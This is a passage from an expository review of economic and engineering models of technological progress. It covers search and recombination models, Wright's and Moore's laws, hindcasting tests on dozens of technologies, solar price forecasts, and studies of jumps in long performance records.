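McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each, using different random numbers in each run. In the first design, four components tied for the slowest improvement. The cost in a single run stayed close to a straight line on logarithmic axes because those four components made up most of the cost and their fluctuations partly cancelled out.

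The second design had one bottleneck, with d = 4, and its next-slowest component had d = 2. In single runs, the cost stalled for long periods because trials rarely improved the bottleneck, then dropped sharply when one did. For a while after a large drop, the next-slowest component made up much of the cost, so the product improved faster. In the third design, two components dominated, and the runs were less erratic than in the second design but more erratic than in the first.

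The average over many runs approaches a power law in all three cases because the steps come at different times in different runs and average out to a smooth slope, as happens in group averages of laboratory animals. But a real technology has only one history, so a smooth average does not explain why the price of solar panels, for example, stayed close to a line. For a single run to stay that close, the model needs several bottlenecks of about equal difficulty. Having many components is not enough if one of them ends up with nearly all the cost, because the effective number of components is then close to one.

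### Testing the search models

The power law depends mainly on how the costs of possible methods are distributed near zero. McNerney and colleagues call their assumption fairly general because it covers any distribution with a valid power-series expansion at zero cost, but it leaves out some plausible cases. If raw materials set a floor on cost, only the part of the cost above the floor follows a power law, and the curve flattens out. If instead the logarithm of a method's cost follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a typical lowest cost falls by 25% per doubling of trials between the 10th and the 100th trial, by 20% from there to the 1,000th, and by 17% from there to the 10,000th. An analyst with noisy data could easily mistake this gentle bend for a straight line, so Wright's law may fit well even where the model's central assumption is false.

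The result depends just as much on every trial ignoring the current design. Engineers usually start from what they have and look for the cause of a particular problem, and McNerney and colleagues concede that an intelligent designer should do better than blind search. If each trial instead multiplied the current cost by a random factor from an unchanging distribution, the chance of improvement would stay the same, and the cost would fall exponentially with the number of trials rather than as a power law. The power law, which is a straight line on two logarithmic axes, arises because better options in the pool become harder to find.

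The result becomes Wright's law only if the number of trials also grows in proportion to the number of units produced. That is plausible for an aircraft plant where engineers can change something on each plane, but no chipmaker tries a new method for every chip. If trials grew only with the square root of output, b would be half as large for the same design, and a 20% learning rate would imply a γd of 1.6 instead of 3.1. McNerney and colleagues list investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as other possible measures of effort, and say that which one to use is seriously debated.

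The measured exponents are also uncertain. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that estimates of learning are generally too high because learning is hard to separate from progress over time. Overestimated exponents would make designs look simpler than they are.

A direct test would compare the design complexities of many products with their learning rates. But γ is hard to measure independently, and d* depends on how finely engineers divide a product. The same car usually has a different design complexity if the matrix lists single parts than if it lists whole systems, such as the fuel system. Drawing up a matrix also takes many interviews with engineers. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, found only one matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew.

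They used patents instead. After reading 60 patents, they chose six word stems that tend to signal a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect, including those of "prevent", "failure" and "overcome". They then counted these words in the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. If interactions slow progress, technologies with lower word counts should improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random selections of 14 technologies.

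This supports the idea that connected designs improve more slowly, but accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the rates. Basnet and Magee attribute part of the rest to differences in how strongly performance depends on the size of a device. The count is also a rough measure, since "failure" indicated an interaction in only 72% of the cases they checked. Inventors in slow-moving fields may simply write more about the drawbacks of older devices. The test also doesn't address the formula b = 1/(γd*), because it uses yearly rates of improvement instead of Wright exponents, and a word count gives no absolute value of d.

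Basnet and Magee cite a physical reason to expect such a difference between technologies, drawn from the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with high-power machines. Chip designers can isolate components electrically because the signals between them carry very little power. In a high-power machine, efficient energy transfer makes the parts depend on one another, and heat and other side effects spread between them. Under the model, we should therefore expect faster progress in chips than in engines.

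Solar panels are harder for the model to explain. Their learning rate roughly halved after 1987 and more than doubled after 2007. If production measures trials, γd would have had to rise from 2.2 to 5.0 and then fall to 1.7. A fixed design cannot produce these changes in the long run, although a stalled bottleneck or changes in profit margins might produce a similar pattern. McNerney and colleagues suggest comparing a technology's successive design matrices with its rate of progress in each period, which would show whether its complexity changes in this way.

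Muth complained that existing theories either failed to fit the main facts or assumed what they were meant to explain. A theory in which workers' skill grows as a power of experience would have the second fault. Muth's own theory assumes less, because many distributions of methods lead to the same kind of curve. But the complaint still partly applies to it, because γ determines the slope and is usually estimated from that slope.

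Search models also don't explain where the trials come from, and they require an enormous number of them. With γd = 3, a 450-fold fall in cost like that of solar panels takes about 90 million times as many trials. The number is so large because the pool of possible methods is fixed in these models. If new inventions add to the pool, far fewer trials are needed.

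## Recombination models: why progress can be exponential in time

In Muth's model, engineers search a fixed pool of methods, and yearly progress slows unless the number of trials keeps growing. Improving a technology at a constant yearly rate therefore requires either more trials each year or better methods to try.

Sugarcane breeding in Barbados shows how much a better pool can help. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) compares two programmes that one research station ran side by side from 1929 to 1939. In the older programme, begun in 1880, breeders tested seedlings from random crossings and by this period needed about 13,000 for each commercial success. In the newer one, they crossed plants to get desired traits. The first five successes took 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine took 2,700, so returns were already falling in the new pool too.

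In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research raises the average quality of the pool from which applied researchers draw. If the average rises by the same amount every year, a constant number of trials per year is enough for steady progress. Improvements are easy to find when the technology in use lags far behind the pool and become rare when it catches up, so the gap between the two settles at a stable level. But the model assumes that basic research advances steadily and doesn't explain why it would.

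### Kortum: more researchers, same pool

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum tried to explain why American research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random, and a technique is patented only if it is better than all earlier ones for the same product.

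As in Muth's search, the nth draw beats all earlier ones, and so yields a patent, with probability 1/n. A sixfold increase in researchers over forty years is about 4.5% a year. If the total number of draws grows at that rate, each year's new draws make up about 4.5% of the total, and each product gets an average of 0.045 patents a year. A growing number of researchers thus produces a constant number of patents per year.

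Productivity then grows at a constant rate only if each patent brings the same average percentage improvement, however good the current technique is. Kortum proves that this requires a Pareto distribution, in which the productivity of a draw exceeds x with probability x^(−β). If cost is one divided by productivity, costs follow the same distribution as in Muth's pool, with β in place of γ. Kortum adds exponential growth in the number of draws.

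### The best of K draws

The Pareto case shows how unpredictable improvements can produce a steady trend. The logarithm of a Pareto draw follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, and the lowest of K such logarithms is 1/(Kβ) on average. The exponential distribution has no memory, which means that the other K − 1 values are spread above the lowest one just as if they started from zero. The second-lowest is therefore 1/((K − 1)β) higher on average, and so on up to the best, which exceeds the runner-up by 1/β. These gaps are independent, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Adding them up gives two formulas that Evenson and Kislev also use:

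average log of the best = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)/β ≈ (ln K + 0.577)/β

variance of the log of the best = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/K²)/β² ≈ 1.645/β²

The average grows without limit, while the variance levels off almost at once, which is why the scatter in Muth's search settles at a fixed size. For β = 3:

| Draws (K) | Average log of the best | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
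|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 0.43 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.80 | 0.43 | 9% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 7.10 | 0.43 | 6% |

The number of improvements and their sizes offset each other. The order in which independent draws arrive does not affect how good the best one is. After the same number of draws, a search that has had three improvements has therefore progressed as far, on average, as one that has had twelve, because its improvements were larger. In the averaging model, where number and size are unrelated, the same expected number of steps would give a relative spread of 37% after a million draws, compared with 9% here.

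If K grows at the rate g per year, average log productivity rises by g/β per year, so productivity follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With g = 4.5% and β = 3, productivity grows by 1.5% a year. Yet any one product improves only once every 22 years on average, and a typical improvement raises its productivity by about 40%. Kortum's total is smooth because it covers many products, which play the same role as the separately improving parts of a single technology.

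The rate also stays steady only if research effort keeps growing. If the number of researchers stopped rising, the growth rate in this example would halve within 22 years. Kortum expects effort to keep growing because a larger population supplies more researchers and enlarges the market, so patents become more valuable as fast as they become harder to get.

The size of the effect is more doubtful. According to *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum's working-paper version, statistical estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1. At those values, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth.

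### Weitzman: ideas that breed

In Kortum's model the pool never changes. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998) instead treats ideas like plant varieties that breeders cross to make new ones. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, and every useful pair becomes a new idea that researchers can combine with all the others.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. The first 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. These make 6,076 further pairs possible, which yield 61 more ideas and bring the stock to 210. If we continue the arithmetic, the stock grows to about 320, 610, 1,900 and then 19,000. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds and then becomes much faster than exponential.

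Weitzman's economy avoids the explosion because it takes resources to turn a possible idea into a usable one. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write this as an equation. If H is the number of new pairs per year and S is research spending, each pair succeeds with a probability π that depends on the spending per pair:

new useful ideas per year = H × π(S/H)

Because H grows faster than S, spending per pair shrinks toward zero. For small amounts, the chance of success is proportional to spending, so π(S/H) ≈ p × S/H, where p is a constant. H then cancels out:

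new useful ideas per year ≈ p × S

Once there are more pairs than anyone can afford to examine, further pairs make no difference. If research receives a constant share of income, and income grows in step with knowledge and capital, then research spending, income, knowledge and capital all grow exponentially together. Tsur and Zemel show that optimal saving and research choices can lead to a constant share, but only in the long run and in economies that start with enough capital. Economies that start with too little stop doing research and stagnate.

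The weakest assumption is that a useful idea always costs the same, 1/p. Kortum's working paper reports that patents per unit of real research spending fell in every US manufacturing industry with available data. Unless firms were patenting a smaller fraction of their inventions, useful ideas were becoming more expensive.

### Jones: combinations and thin tails

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines the two approaches. An idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is a random draw, and the economy uses the best one. Jones asks why the draws should come from a Pareto distribution, and shows that growth does not require one if the number of draws rises fast enough.

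Suppose that productivity itself, rather than its logarithm, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. By the derivation above, the best of K draws averages ln K + 0.577. If K grows exponentially, productivity rises by the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. But if the draws are recipes, each using some subset of N ingredients, then K = 2^N and ln K = 0.69N. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes, the best of which averages 7.5. Twenty make about a million, with a best of 14.4, and forty make about a trillion, with a best of 28.3. Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles productivity, so exponential growth in N gives exponential growth in productivity.

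The result holds for several familiar distributions, but not for all.

| Distribution of recipes | Best recipe when K grows exponentially | Best recipe when K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Constant percentage growth | Explosive growth |
| Lognormal | Falling percentage growth | Accelerating percentage growth |
| Exponential | Constant absolute gains | Constant percentage growth, at the rate of N |
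| Normal | Shrinking absolute gains | Constant percentage growth, at half the rate of N |
| Gompertz (even thinner tail) | Rapidly shrinking absolute gains | Constant absolute gains |

Jones's model also implies that progress becomes smoother over time. With the exponential distribution, the standard deviation of the best combination's value stays near 1.28 while its mean keeps growing. The standard deviation is therefore 17% of the mean with ten ingredients, 9% with twenty and under 5% with forty. Improvements become more frequent and smaller in percentage terms, whereas in Kortum's model their frequency and average percentage size stay the same.

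Patent counts support Jones's version. Kortum had emphasised that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, but in 2019 they received 186,000. Legal changes may explain part of the rise, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Economic growth showed no comparable jump, so these counts are at best a rough measure of improvement steps.

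The hardest assumption to accept is that researchers can evaluate 2^N recipes. With 300 ingredients, there are more recipes than atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that experts can dismiss most combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most lines of play. One such combination is chicken ice cream, an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof. But the model then relies on experts to rule out most recipes, and it does not explain how they can keep doing so as the number of recipes grows.

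The model also treats draws as independent, although recipes that share most of their ingredients probably perform alike. Jones expects the result to hold if this similarity fades quickly as recipes diverge, but leaves the question open. Incentives are another problem, because if each new best recipe barely beats the runner-up, its owner can charge only a small markup, and the reward for research shrinks. Jones concludes that the model needs a richer theory of markups.

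### Building blocks, bursts and stalls

These models treat ideas as interchangeable, but some inventions make many others possible. Arthur and Polak simulated this with logic circuits in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their program started with a single elementary gate and a list of useful functions to aim for, such as adding two numbers. At each step it wired together up to 12 existing components at random. It kept the new circuit if that circuit came closer to one of the functions than any existing circuit, or did the same job with fewer parts. It could then use the circuit as a component in later ones.

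Some runs of Arthur and Polak's program produced circuits that correctly add two 8-bit numbers. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same numbers of inputs and outputs, so blind trials would practically never have found one. The program had to find simpler circuits first. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, a circuit that adds two bits and a carry, the program did not produce even a 2-bit adder in a million steps.

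Progress in these runs was slow at first, and later successes came in clusters. For example, once the program had a circuit for the logical "or", it soon produced versions with three, four and five inputs. Like correlated steps in the averaging model, these clusters make the total more erratic than the same number of independent inventions would. But the simulation counts useful circuits rather than tracking the cost of one product, so we cannot use it to estimate how large the jumps in a cost curve should be.

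Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, show when recombination runs smoothly and when it stalls. In their simulation, each idea takes part in one attempted pairing per time step on average, and each attempt succeeds with probability P. The stock of ideas then grows by the factor 1 + P/2 per step, so its logarithm rises by

K = ln(1 + P/2)

where K now stands for a growth rate, not a number of draws. For P = 0.25, K is 0.118. But if each new idea may use a basic idea only once, n basic ideas allow at most 2^n − 1 combinations. Five basic ideas allow 31, ten allow 1,023 and twenty allow more than a million. Growth stops at this ceiling until science supplies another basic idea.

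Runs that began with twenty basic ideas grew smoothly at about the predicted rate, however slowly new ideas arrived. Runs that began with five did so only if new ideas arrived quickly; otherwise, growth was bumpy and averaged as little as 0.039 per step. One run that began with ten grew smoothly for a long time and then started to stall because it had used up its reserve of combinations, so a long period of smooth growth does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

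Basnet and Magee assume that all technologies draw on the same stock of ideas. To explain why some improve faster than others, they multiply the growth rate of that stock by two properties of each technology:

yearly improvement in log performance = K × A/d

Here d is the number of components that a change affects, as in the design-complexity model of McNerney and colleagues. The parameter A measures how strongly performance depends on size. A furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows with its surface area. Making it 10% larger in each dimension therefore raises capacity per dollar by about 10%, so A = 1. Shrinking a chip's features by 10% raises its computing speed per unit of volume by 37%, because the transistors switch faster and more of them fit, so A = 3. With d = 3 for both, the furnace would improve by 0.039 a year and the chip by 0.118. Chips have improved about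 seven times as fast as combustion engines, but Basnet and Magee estimate that A is only three or four times as large for chips. They acknowledge that comparing two technologies is not a rigorous test.

They also acknowledge that the exponential trend depends on inventors making more attempts as the stock of ideas grows. If the number of attempts stayed constant, growth in the stock would slow. To support this assumption, they cite the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and the number of engineering graduates.

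Differences in effort do not seem to explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Magee and other MIT researchers later predicted improvement rates for nearly all definable technologies, ranging from 2% to 216% a year. MIT News reported in 2021 that the number of patents in a field was not a strong indicator of its rate. Basnet and Magee conclude that research anywhere adds to a common stock of ideas, while each technology's physics and design determine how much it benefits. But a comparison across fields cannot show what would happen if one field's effort stopped growing. Firms may put the most research into technologies that are hard to improve, which would hide the effect of effort. Chipmakers, for instance, greatly expanded their research while the rate of progress stayed about the same.

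## Forecasting tests on dozens of technologies

Researchers can test forecasts on old records by fitting a straight line to costs up to some year and checking whether later costs fall near it. This test, which they call hindcasting, is stricter than fitting a line to all the past costs at once, because the later costs can't influence the line.

### Six formulas compared

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six formulas for the logarithm of cost by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies. The records covered 10 to 39 years.

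| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a lag | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
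| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Excluded because of large, inconsistent errors |

For each technology and formula, they picked a past year, fitted the formula to the earlier data, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. Repeating this for other starting years gave 37,745 forecast errors for the five formulas left after they excluded Nordhaus's. By their estimates, a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by nearly a factor of three after twenty.

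The choice of formula made little difference. Wright's law beat Moore's with only borderline statistical significance, and the technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the formulas did. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a typical sign of overfitting. It is prone to this because the effects of time and production are hard to separate in a short record.

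Goddard's formula attributes falling costs to economies of scale alone. It did worse at short horizons, which suggests that past production matters as well as current output. But its forecasts were close enough in accuracy to the others that Nagy and colleagues think economies of scale are important too. Technologies with shrinking output would be a better test, but the data contain very few.

The comparison also favours Wright's law because its forecasts used production figures from later years, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Moore's law needs only the date. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that there is still no generally accepted best method.

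### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues forecast from a trend line, even when the latest cost was well above or below it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, start from the latest cost instead. In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost, y, is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, n(t) is a random shock, and K, the typical size of the shocks, is the volatility. In a random walk, a bad year raises the expected cost in all later years, whereas in a trend-line model the cost is expected to return to the trend.

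The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods. This favours the averaging model over a single search of a fixed pool, because under a single search the cost would tend to return to its earlier trend line. But the evidence is weak because many of the records have only 15 or 20 yearly values, too few for a reliable formal test.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years to the latest log cost. If K is known, the expected squared error is

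K²(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term τ²/m comes from an error in estimating the drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. With five years of past changes (m = 5), the two terms are equal at a horizon of five years, and at twenty years the drift error contributes four times as much as the new shocks. With 33 years of past changes, the new shocks still contribute more at twenty years.

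Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each of which used only six years of costs and looked up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but they were about twice as large as the formula implied. A better match came from letting part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

With θ = 0.63, the model matched the size of the forecast errors at nearly all horizons. But when Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from each technology's record, the average was only 0.27. Averaging prices over each year could by itself produce this value, since yearly averages of a random walk have correlated changes equivalent to θ = 0.27.

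It is unclear why a higher value is needed to fit the errors. If the drift changed over time, errors would be larger, but using older data should also make forecasts worse. Farmer and Lafond instead found that forecasts improved with longer histories, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. This is some of the best evidence that long-run rates of progress are fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond also put all the errors on a common scale, because missing the price by 30% in one year is ordinary for memory chips but extraordinary for milk. They divided each error by the technology's own volatility and by the growth in error expected at that horizon. The results from different technologies and horizons fell close to a single curve, the Student distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails because the volatility is itself an estimate. Forecasters can therefore use the record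 of many technologies to judge how uncertain a forecast for one of them should be.

If a few huge inventions drove most of the progress, we might expect more extreme errors than this curve predicts. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of them, although some technologies have large jumps in their records. Progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, but few records are long enough to test this.

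### Why Wright's law does no better

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with Wright's law, in which the expected yearly change in log cost depends on the growth of experience. They used the actual production of later years to make these forecasts. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. An earlier test by Alberth had found Wright's law far better.

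The two laws forecast alike because experience grows so smoothly. Let r be the average yearly growth of log experience, s its volatility, and σ the volatility of cost that remains after accounting for production. If r is the same in the future as in the past, the expected squared error of Wright's law is

σ²(τ + (τ²/m) × r²/(r² + s²))

If experience grows at a constant rate, s is zero and the formula has the same form as Moore's. Erratic growth reduces the error because forecasters can see how costs respond when production speeds up or slows down. For transistors, r²/(r² + s²) is 0.96, so this reduction is negligible. For wind turbines, whose experience grew much less evenly, the ratio is 0.53.

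Production also explains little of the yearly noise in prices. Accounting for production lowers the volatility of solar panel prices only from 0.153 to 0.145, and that of memory chip prices from 0.383 to 0.380. For hard disk drives, using Wright's law to account for production increases the unexplained variation.

The difference matters for policy, because a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it only if production itself lowers costs. Forecasts may distinguish between the laws once production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so growth must slow. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if Moore's law continues to hold, and $12–15 under Wright's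 law with plausible growth in production. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

### How the solar forecasts have fared

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar panels, starting from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013. Using a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and θ = 0.63, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

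Three later prices provide a check on the forecasts below, which follow from Farmer and Lafond's formula and are in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a global price for 2023. NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, reports the global spot price in December 2024. *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026) gives a July 2026 benchmark price for panels exported from China.

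| Date | Central forecast per watt | 95% range | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | $0.26 (in 2020 dollars) |
| December 2024 | $0.27 | $0.06–1.24 | $0.09 |
| July 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04–1.21 | $0.11 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | – |

All three prices are within the range, but how good the forecast looks depends on which price is used. The 2023 figure is close to the central forecast. The spot price of December 2024 was only a third of it and, adjusted for inflation, near the bottom of the range. American buyers, who face import duties, paid an average of 29 cents in the third quarter of 2024, according to NREL. The ranges are also so wide that prices are unlikely to fall outside them. For 2030, the top is 57 times the bottom.

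Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that electricity from new large solar plants cost 6.1 cents in 2020, in 2025 dollars. Nagy and colleagues estimated that electricity from large plants costs about two-thirds as much as electricity from home systems, so the equivalent home cost is about 9 cents. This is within their range, and adjusting for inflation brings it closer to their central forecast.

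Their forecast for 2030, 2 cents for home systems, now looks too low. The cost at large plants has stayed at 4.3 to 4.4 cents since 2023. Even adjusted for inflation, it would have to fall by more than half in five years to match the forecast. But the estimated range goes up to 11 cents, and Dardour and colleagues attribute part of the recent standstill to higher financing costs in China.

Baumgärtner and Farmer write that the actual costs of renewables have typically stayed within the 95% intervals of such forecasts. Farmer helped develop the method, so their assessment is not independent. But the alternatives did worse. The large models used in climate policy long, and substantially, overestimated the future cost of renewables, and for decades expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

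Extending the past trend in a product's total cost can still give a wrong forecast if the costs of its parts follow different trends. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

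### How many steps a year?

Drift and volatility also give a rough count of improvements. If volatility divided by drift is taken as the relative spread in the random-sum formula, the number of steps per year, for steps of unevenness c, is

N = (1 + c²) × (drift/volatility)²

The step counts below are a new calculation from Lafond and colleagues' estimates, not a result of theirs.

| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Equal steps per year | Price cut per equal step | Steps per year if c = 1 |
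|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.240 | 4.3 | 11% | 8.6 |
| DRAM memory chips | −0.446 | 0.383 | 1.4 | 28% | 2.7 |
| Solar panels | −0.121 | 0.153 | 0.6 | 18% | 1.3 |

Taken literally, the formula implies that solar panels improved through one 18% price cut every 19 months, and that primary aluminium improved in equal steps, one every 13 years. Engineers surely made improvements more often than that, so either much of the volatility must have other causes or the improvements were far from independent.

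Solar panel prices change for reasons other than invention. In the formula, the price can fall or stand still but never rise, yet actual prices have risen several times. Nagy and colleagues attribute the rise before 2009 partly to the cost of materials. Dardour and colleagues report that prices rose 5–14% in early 2026 as demand strengthened and stocks ran low. SMM's market analysis *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) describes how weak demand and stock clearances outside China pushed prices down in July, before Chinese manufacturers raised their asking prices in August because materials and production cost more. If such swings caused three-quarters of the variance in solar prices, the true number of steps would be four times the estimate.

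Measurement errors have a similar effect. A price recorded 10% too high in one year creates a false rise followed by a false fall. Switching data sources can also create a jump. The solar series from Our World in Data, for example, switches to a different price index in late 2013.

Correlation between yearly improvements lowers the estimated number of equal steps further. With θ = 0.63, the variance of progress over long periods is 1.9 times what independent yearly changes would give, which leaves solar panels with one equal step every three years. Uncertainty in the drift alone makes the solar record compatible with anything from 0.2 to 1.2 equal steps a year.

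Technologies that improve faster are generally more volatile. Volatility would grow with the square root of drift if they had more steps of the same size, and in proportion to drift if they had the same number of larger steps. Farmer and Lafond estimated that volatility grows as drift to the power of 0.72, which is between the two. On this reading, a technology that improves ten times as fast has about 3.6 times as many steps, each about 2.8 times as large.

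### Which technologies the data leave out

Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. A technology that fails early rarely leaves such a record. Many of the chemical series come from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and cover years when output often grew by around 10% a year. Lafond and colleagues think even the familiar 20% learning rate from early aircraft studies almost certainly reflects a biased sample.

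Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the test was easier than real forecasting. The forecast errors grew in much the same way when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, so the result does not depend on a few of them. But removing technologies at random cannot correct a bias that they all share.

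The tests therefore don't measure how likely a new technology is to start improving steadily. Many products never do. Farmer and Lafond note that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. In related work on more than a hundred minerals, Farmer and other collaborators found none whose price had changed by as much as a factor of ten over a century.

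## Searches for jumps in long technology records

Most of the forecasting tests used yearly costs or prices. Records of performance, such as the efficiency of the best lamp on sale, often look much less smooth. In 2005, marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported that performance tends to rise in irregular steps rather than along a single S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for many years while arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook them. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in the lead.

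### The step-and-wait model

Sood, James and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting model in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012). Their data cover 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. Each of the 804 yearly values is the best performance of any product on sale, measured in units such as lumens per watt for lamps. Any improvement, however small, counts as a step.

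In the model, performance stands still for a random time and then leaps by a random amount. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, which the model estimates partly from that technology's past and partly from the others. Suppose a technology has had n steps, which together raised the logarithm of its performance by S. Leaving aside adjustments for such things as its age and the number of its competitors, the expected next step is

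M(B + S)/(Mn + A)

where M, A and B are constants fitted to all the technologies. A new technology with no steps behind it gets the general average, MB/A. As n grows, the forecast approaches S/n, the technology's own average. The formula for the next wait has the same form.

| Technology | Average step in performance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | +12% | 19.7 years |
| Gas-discharge lamps | +31% | 14.0 years |
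| LED lamps | +40% | 3.6 years |
| Magnetic storage | +42% | 1.3 years |
| Optical discs | 3.6 times | 10.8 years |
| Optical fibre | 8.9 times | 1.9 years |

At these rates, magnetic storage has about 24 steps in thirty years, so its record can look fairly straight on a long chart. Incandescent lamps have only one or two. Longer waits did not generally come with larger steps. Across the 25 technologies, the correlation between step size and wait was −0.32, and the more recent technologies tended to have both larger steps and shorter waits.

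Sood and colleagues tested the model by withholding the last five years of each record and forecasting them. Every method started from the last known value, as random-walk forecasts do. Each method had a basic version and a fuller one that also used information about the technology's history and market.

| Method | Typical error, basic version | Typical error, fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth (Moore's law) | Factor of 1.57 | Factor of 1.35 |
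| Three S-shaped curves | 1.31–1.36 | 1.36–1.75 |
| Step and wait | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| No change at all | 1.27 | – |

Among the basic versions, step and wait had the smallest typical error, and predicting no change came second. Many of the technologies hardly changed in five years, which increased the error of any curve that kept rising. The test is therefore better evidence that technologies stand still for periods than that the model can predict jumps. For LED lamps, the fuller step-and-wait forecast was off by a factor of about four, slightly worse than the exponential growth forecast.

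Sood and colleagues also built their data in a way that favours flat stretches. They tracked the best performance on sale, which changes only when somebody launches a better product, and assumed no small improvements between the recorded steps. They conclude that Moore's law, which they define as a doubling every 18 months, does not hold across markets. But the generalised law allows each technology its own rate, and their fitted rates ranged from about 1% a year to a doubling every 14 months.

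### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

Katja Grace and other researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, searched for much larger jumps. Some of their records go back thousands of years. They measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came, as described in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Suppose a quantity last stood at 600 and had been growing by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. Unlike the step-and-wait model, this method does not count a leap that only makes up for a long standstill.

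AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. They then judged which jumps clearly broke with an established trend, since a point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or noisy data. Only 14 of the 39 largest jumps did, and they came from ten events, including the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the first nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser.

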